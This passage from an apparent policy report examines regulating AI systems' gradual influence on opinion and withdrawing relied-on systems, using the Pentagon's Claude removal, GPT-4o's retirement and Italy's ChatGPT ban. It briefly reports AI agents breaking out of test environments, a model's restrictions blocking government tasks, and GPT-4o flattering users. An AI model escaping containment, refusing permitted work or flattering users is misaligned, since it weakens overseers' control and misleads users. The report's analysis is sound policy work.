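The hardest objection is that the state has its own interest in what people think, and an authority that measures how an AI system changes political opinion is well placed to demand changes that suit the government. This fear is realistic, since China's 2023 rules on generative AI require output to uphold "core socialist values". The danger can also arise in a democracy, even without bad intentions. One of Lund's examples of a societal risk is a system that mostly shows people content claiming that EU regulation suppresses innovation. If EU regulators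 treated this as a harm to correct, they would be judging criticism of themselves.

If the matter is left to companies, somebody whom voters cannot remove decides which leans to correct, so the result is still not neutral. Separating measurement from judgement can reduce the risk. An independent body could publish how far, and in which direction, a system shifts opinion, using the same method for every topic and party and without seeing any individual's conversations. A regulator could intervene without taking sides where an answer is wrong by a standard all sides accept, as when a chatbot recommends a party that disagrees with the voter on most issues. For other shifts, publishing the measurements may be the most a government should do, since users, journalists and rival companies can then respond.

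The DSA does not draw this line. The company, its auditor and finally the Commission and the courts decide what counts as a "negative effect" on public debate. That vagueness lets the law cover effects that nobody foresaw when the EU adopted it in 2022, but it also gives officials room to misuse it.

### Which evidence has a legal source

The table compares the evidence described as necessary in earlier sections with the powers that European regulators have now or will have once the postponed duties apply.

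| Evidence | Legal source in the EU | What the law does not provide |
|---|---|---|
| User counts | DSA, Article 24: average monthly users, published every six months. AI Act, Annex XIII: users as a ground for designating a model | Time spent on the service; people reached through other companies' products |
| Version history | AI Act, Article 53: current documentation of a model, on request. DSA, Articles 40 and 72: explanations of algorithms and orders to keep documents | A dated public log of every change, including changes to standing instructions |
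| Holdout results | DSA, Article 40: access to the results of tests that a company has already run | A duty to run a holdout, or to measure opinions in one |
| Long-run data | DSA, Article 34: documents behind each risk assessment, kept for at least three years | Random samples of conversations from before anyone suspected a problem; surveys that follow the same users |
| Institutional dependence | AI Act, Articles 49 and 72: registration and monitoring of high-risk systems, mostly from December 2027. Separate registers of suppliers in finance | A list of which private employers rely on which underlying model; comparisons of their decisions |

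## Withdrawing a system that many people rely on

By the time a regulator has enough of this evidence to conclude that an AI system influences people for the worse, people may have built their work and habits around it, as Collingridge's dilemma predicts. Removing the system is the strongest remedy, and three cases give some idea of how disruptive that can be: the Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026, OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o, and Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023. Gradual influence was not the stated reason for any of them.

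### Who can order a withdrawal

A company can withdraw its own product at any time, usually without asking its users. A customer can stop using a product, and a very large customer can make its suppliers stop using it too. A regulator, however, needs a legal ground to order a withdrawal, and most of the grounds in EU law are poorly suited to gradual influence.

Under the EU's AI Act, national authorities supervise most AI systems. If a system presents a risk and breaks the Act's rules, Article 79 lets them require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. In the Act's terms, withdrawal stops a system from reaching new customers, while recall also takes it away from existing ones. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still endanger health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. These might include a hiring tool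 whose errors repeatedly affect the same people.

Authorities can also act without evidence of harm. According to the official summary in the European Commission's *Article 83*, they can restrict, prohibit, withdraw or recall a high-risk system if its maker fails to register it or supply technical documents and does not correct the failure. A missing document is much easier to prove than a slow change in an employer's decisions. However, most duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027.

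The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office also supervises systems whose maker built the underlying model, so it is responsible for both ChatGPT and the model behind it. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to "request" that a company meet its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Although the text says "request", the Commission can fine a company that refuses.

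The Commission does not appear to have used its power to withdraw a model. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that on 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments, a Commission spokesman said it could withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". In early December the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, though formal proceedings might follow within weeks. If the Commission has moved this cautiously after hacking, it is unlikely to recall a model over a small shift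 in opinion.

Regulators have narrower powers under other European laws. Data protection authorities can ban a company from processing personal data, which is how Italy took ChatGPT offline, but a political lean does not in itself breach data protection law. Under the Digital Services Act, regulators can ask a court to block a service temporarily, but only as a last resort and only if the infringement involves a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

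Users can also lose a system because of a decision in another country. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would abruptly disable its most advanced models after the United States imposed new restrictions, according to StartupCafe's *Comisia Europeană analizează efectele deciziei Anthropic de a restricţiona accesul la modelele* (2026). The European Commission had to assess the practical consequences, and it warned that the restrictions should not be discriminatory, as Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reports. European institutions therefore need a plan for losing a model even if no European regulator orders a withdrawal.

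### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

Claude was the first AI model approved for the American military's classified networks. It also ran inside Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that the Pentagon uses to organise intelligence. According to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, staff fed data from satellite images and drone footage into Claude and other models, for example to identify potential targets. Officials also used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors.

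The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk" and gave the Pentagon six months to stop using its products. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, so the phase-out began while the military was using Claude in a war.

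The order soon met practical obstacles. Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. In the same report, published by Military Times, an official said some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel. Palantir had used Anthropic's programming tool to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows, so it had to rebuild parts of the software as well as replace the model.

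Some staff resisted. A Pentagon technologist said colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to automate tasks. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. If people expect an order to be reversed, they can reasonably put off the work of obeying it, so a deadline becomes less credible the longer a dispute continues.

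The Pentagon missed its deadline. In September its technology chief, Emil Michael, said about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said all the Maven work had moved "months ago". But the BBC's sources said the department was still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran, and several said staff had used it through Maven. Both accounts could be true if the Maven work moved early and other systems kept Claude, but outsiders cannot check. On 5 October the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

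The removal therefore took 220 days, about five and a half weeks longer than Hegseth had allowed but much less than the 12 to 18 months Saunders had estimated for certifying one replacement system. His estimate may have been too high. The Pentagon may also have sped up its checks, or removed Claude from some systems before a replacement was ready. A regulator that doesn't know which of these happened should not assume that a comparable institution could safely stop using a system in seven months.

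Losing Claude affected some users more than others. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, reports that parts of the National Security Agency had already lost access in June to Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most powerful models. Michael said that Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster. A contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Neither opinion can replace a test, because Michael was defending a decision and the contractor stood to lose a tool.

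Michael also said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on one model, whatever the merits of the dispute. He wanted several models mainly so that the military would not be stuck with one that fell behind. Having several also makes it easier to remove any one of them, provided staff have used the others for the same work.

The Pentagon could have tested whether Claude influenced its decisions. Its systems moved to new models at different times, so analysts could have given the same intelligence to teams that had switched and teams that had not, and compared their briefs. Nobody has published such a comparison. It remains unknown whether the new models select different facts for commanders, or whether officials would notice if they did.

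### What the courts decided

The US government had used two laws against Anthropic, and the courts ruled differently on each. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California. She found that the government had misused the first law and unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that the Pentagon could keep excluding Claude under the second law, MeriTalk reports.

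Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the courts differed over whether the government had to show bad intent. The California court required this under the first law. The Washington majority decided that the second law did not require it, but the dissenting judge thought it did.

The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) shows that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic over a contract term. The judges accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing some tasks for government users, and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear a refusal during a military operation. Gradual influence is a different problem from refusal, because a system can do everything officials ask and still change what they decide.

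Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has overturned similar rulings before. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

Seventeen former national security officials have supported Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They point out that Hegseth announced the result four days before he made his formal determination on 3 March, and they warn that the ruling would let any administration punish a company that falls out of favour. The same danger would arise if governments could remove systems for having a political lean, because a government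 could call a model unreliable when it disliked the model's answers. A regulator should therefore have to publish its evidence of influence before it orders a withdrawal.

The withdrawal also burdened companies outside the Pentagon. Contractors had to find out where they used Claude and start removing it, and Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

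### OpenAI's removal and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they had designed their work around the older model and others because they felt attached to it. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying users, who had to select it from a menu.

OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o went more smoothly. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, and that it had used the complaints from August to improve the personality of newer models and give users more control over it. Users protested again, but OpenAI kept to its date.

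The 0.1% figure would amount to 800,000 people if it applied to the 800 million weekly users that ChatGPT had in October 2025. It also understates loyalty to the model, since most users could not select it. If 5% of users were paying, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. People who relied on the model every day for company or support might also suffer much more from its removal than the average user.

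In *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"*, Huiqian Lai (2026) studied the August protests by analysing 1,482 social media posts from the #Keep4o campaign. Some users had made GPT-4o part of their professional routines, and others described it as a unique companion. Lai concludes that the loss of choice helped turn these separate complaints into a shared protest about users' rights.

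Lai's sample consists of people who joined the debate, so it cannot show how most users felt. Protest also cannot show whether a model was good for people. The April 2025 update had made GPT-4o flatter its users, and people a model flatters may miss it more than people it corrects. But someone may also grieve for a model that gave them useful support during an illness. A regulator would have to find out how people fared after losing the model, and asking only protesters would give a distorted answer.

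A withdrawal is easier when users like the replacement, but such a replacement can preserve the reliance that the withdrawal was meant to reduce. If OpenAI had made the new model exactly as warm as GPT-4o, users would have had little reason to protest, but their emotional reliance would probably have stayed the same. OpenAI's tests suggest that GPT-5's replies encourage this reliance less than GPT-4o's did, but the tests did not track the people who had switched.

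### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting the data it used in training, told people too little about the collection, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy, then restored it on 28 April after adding privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data, and an age check.

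To measure the ban's effect, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reports that output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools that hide a user's location, so some of the recovery may be due to people getting round the ban.

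A fall of half within two days is surprisingly large for a product that was four months old. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later study by the same researchers, used daily data on more than 36,000 programmers. It found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. These opposite effects help explain why the overall change was not significant. The first result is therefore a poor basis for predicting how much harm a ban would do.

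The suspension did make OpenAI change its product within a month, because the authority asked for specific improvements that the company could make quickly. A gradual influence on opinion would be harder to remedy, and suspending ChatGPT for a month would be unlikely to reveal whether that influence existed. Programmers also rely on AI far more than they did in 2023. A ban today would interrupt their use of tools that write and test whole programs, and fewer people might remember how to work without them.

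### When people lose the skill

People who stop practising a skill because a system does the work may be unable to take over when the system is withdrawn. The best-known evidence of such deskilling comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen.

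The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so beginners who had never learned to work without AI can't explain the drop.

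But this was an observational study, and the centres' workload also rose, from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Critics pointed out that busier, more tired doctors might have found fewer growths even if their skills were intact. The patients may also have been different. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the second period, a lower share than they had found without it in the first. Either the doctors' skills fell so much that AI could not make up the loss, or something unrelated to skill had made adenomas rarer or harder to find. A control group of centres that never introduced AI would have helped to separate these explanations.

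If the doctors had lost skill, removing AI would at first have lowered detection from 25.3% to about 22.4%. Comparing 25.3% with the original 28.4% would miss this drop and could suggest that removing AI would improve detection. Nobody in the study withdrew AI and followed the doctors afterwards, so it gives no estimate of how quickly they would have recovered.

Later experiments have used random assignment, but they study learning, not the loss of an existing skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a test of what they had learned, against 67% for the others, and were not significantly faster. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found something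 similar among nearly a thousand Turkish school students. Students who had practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 17% worse in a later exam than those who had practised without one, but a version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

Relying on an AI system does not always weaken people's skills. The customer-support agents in Wu's account kept their faster pace when their AI assistant went down, which suggests they had learned from it. Users may be better prepared to lose a system that explains its advice or shows good examples than one that only supplies the answer.

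Where skills have declined, the harm from withdrawing an AI system comes before the benefit. Suppose an office decides 10,000 benefit claims a month and gets 400 of them wrong with its AI system. Without the system, its out-of-practice staff get 600 wrong in each of the first three months and 200 a month after that. After three months, the office has made 1,800 errors instead of 1,200, and the withdrawal looks like a failure. From the fourth month, it makes 200 fewer errors a month than it would have with the system, so the totals are equal after six months and lower without the system after that. Retraining the staff before the withdrawal would shorten or prevent the initial rise in errors.

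### Why the costs need separate remedies

These cases involve different problems, and a remedy for one may not help with another. The Pentagon's main difficulty was technical integration, which money, time and engineers can overcome, but these would not help someone who misses GPT-4o as a companion. That person may need a gradual change, help from other people, and a chance to save old conversations. People who have lost a skill need practice to regain it, and an institution can start that practice while the system is still running.

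A lack of substitutes is a separate problem. One US official told Vincent that a task that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official blamed missing features in the government's version, such as the ability to build automated agents, so a better model alone would not have solved the problem. If the approved substitute is much worse, staff will be tempted to use the withdrawn system privately, where neither their employer nor a regulator can see what it does.

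Substitutes that are too similar cause the opposite problem. Suppose a system shifts its users' opinions by one point and a regulator removes it. If 80% of the users move to a rival with nine-tenths of the effect, the average shift is still 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 points, so the withdrawal removes only 28% of the influence. This is a realistic concern because competing models have such similar leans. A regulator should therefore test the likely substitutes before ordering a withdrawal. If they all share the lean, a standard for every company would probably do more good than removing one product.

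Even a perfect substitute would not reverse the influence the old system has already had. In the simple model of repeated use, half of a very persistent shift (r = 0.99) remains after a person has missed 69 uses. Posts and reports that people wrote with the old system stay in circulation even longer.

### Alternatives to full withdrawal

Regulators can often correct an influence without removing the whole system.

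| Measure | Example | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full withdrawal | The Pentagon's removal of Claude | Ends direct exposure to the system | Users lose its benefits and may move to a similar system |
| Rollback to an earlier version | OpenAI's reversal of the April 2025 update | Takes about a day if the company has kept the old version | The old version may share the lean |
| Altered default | GPT-4o from August 2025 to February 2026 | Most users move while a few keep what they need | The most attached users are likely to stay |
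| Limit on one use | The Dutch regulator's call for chatbots to stop recommending parties | Keeps the system's other uses | Users may get round it, and it misses a lean spread over many tasks |

Rolling back to an earlier version works best when a particular update caused the problem and the regulator notices quickly. After several years and dozens of updates, there may be no earlier version that is both free of the lean and good enough to use. Old versions may also lack recent security fixes.

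Changing a default is a suitable remedy when a system's slant comes from its settings. X could remove the guideline that slanted Grok's explanations, and a supplier of hiring software could change its tool's default cut-off score. The change also reaches the majority of users, who never open the settings menu. GPT-4o remained available to paying users for months, and this served as an unplanned transition because nearly everyone had stopped using the model by the time OpenAI retired it.

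A limit on one use is best when the harm comes from a recognisable task. The EU, for example, banned systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, effective 2 December 2026, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban leaves other image generation legal. A similar rule would be much harder to write for a slight political lean that appears in homework help, news summaries and letters to landlords. Even companies' simpler attempts to stop voting advice often failed.

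A regulator should normally start with the narrowest measure that deals with the cause, then check whether the influence falls. Full withdrawal makes sense if the harm is severe, if the company can't find or correct the cause, or if narrower measures have failed. If nobody can explain a system, an institution may also reasonably stop using it for decisions about people's rights but keep using it to draft emails.

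### How to remove a system

Preparation for a withdrawal should start with a list of who depends on the system, made before anyone proposes withdrawing it. The Pentagon told contractors to assess and report their reliance on Anthropic only after it had decided to exclude the company. Government AI inventories are a starting point, but the list should also cover other companies' products that contain the model, workflows that staff have built themselves, and decisions that rely on the system's summaries. For a consumer product, the company should estimate how many people use it heavily for emotional support or for help with a disability, because the average user's experience would be a poor guide to theirs.

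Institutions need a fallback that they have tested on real work. A contract with a second supplier is not enough if nobody has connected the supplier's model or checked its answers. A hospital or benefits office can run part of its work without AI every month, which keeps staff in practice and shows how many cases they can handle. If a benefits office's staff can decide only 6,000 of the 10,000 claims it receives each month, the backlog will grow by 4,000 claims each month without the system. The office should arrange extra staff or a substitute before the system is withdrawn.

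Users should have notice, an explanation and a fixed date. OpenAI gave none of these to GPT-4o's users in August 2025 and had to reverse its decision. Two weeks' notice was enough for most people in 2026, but it would be far too short for a hospital. But long notice gives people time to lobby or delay, as some federal staff did. Published intermediate deadlines and a rule on who can have an extension would help. In an emergency, such as a system giving dangerous medical advice, the regulator should stop that use at once and give notice only for the other uses.

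Removing a system in stages lets a regulator measure how it was affecting decisions. If the benefits office suspects that its system makes staff refuse too few or too many claims, it can randomly choose half of the claims for staff to decide without the system. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the refusal rate from 20% to 22%, it would need about 6,500 claims in each half, or roughly six weeks' work. Different staff should preferably handle each half, because people can carry a system's bias into decisions they make without it. This requires more claims, however, because groups of staff differ in strictness.

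Withdrawing the system from some randomly chosen people first leaves the others exposed to a system that the regulator already suspects. That would be wrong if the harm were severe and certain. But if the influence is small and has built up over years, a few more weeks add little to the exposure, and without a comparison between the two groups, nobody may ever learn whether the removal helped. Random choice is also a fair way to decide who goes first when an office cannot switch everyone at once.

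The regulator should keep measuring after the last user has switched. Results from the first months mainly reflect disruption, so the benefits office in the earlier example would have had to wait more than six months to see a net gain. The regulator should track errors, delays and complaints, and find out which systems people now use. To detect changes in opinion, it should question the same people before the removal and again months later. It should also require the maker to keep a working copy of the withdrawn version, because otherwise researchers could not test it against its replacement or settle a later dispute about what it did.
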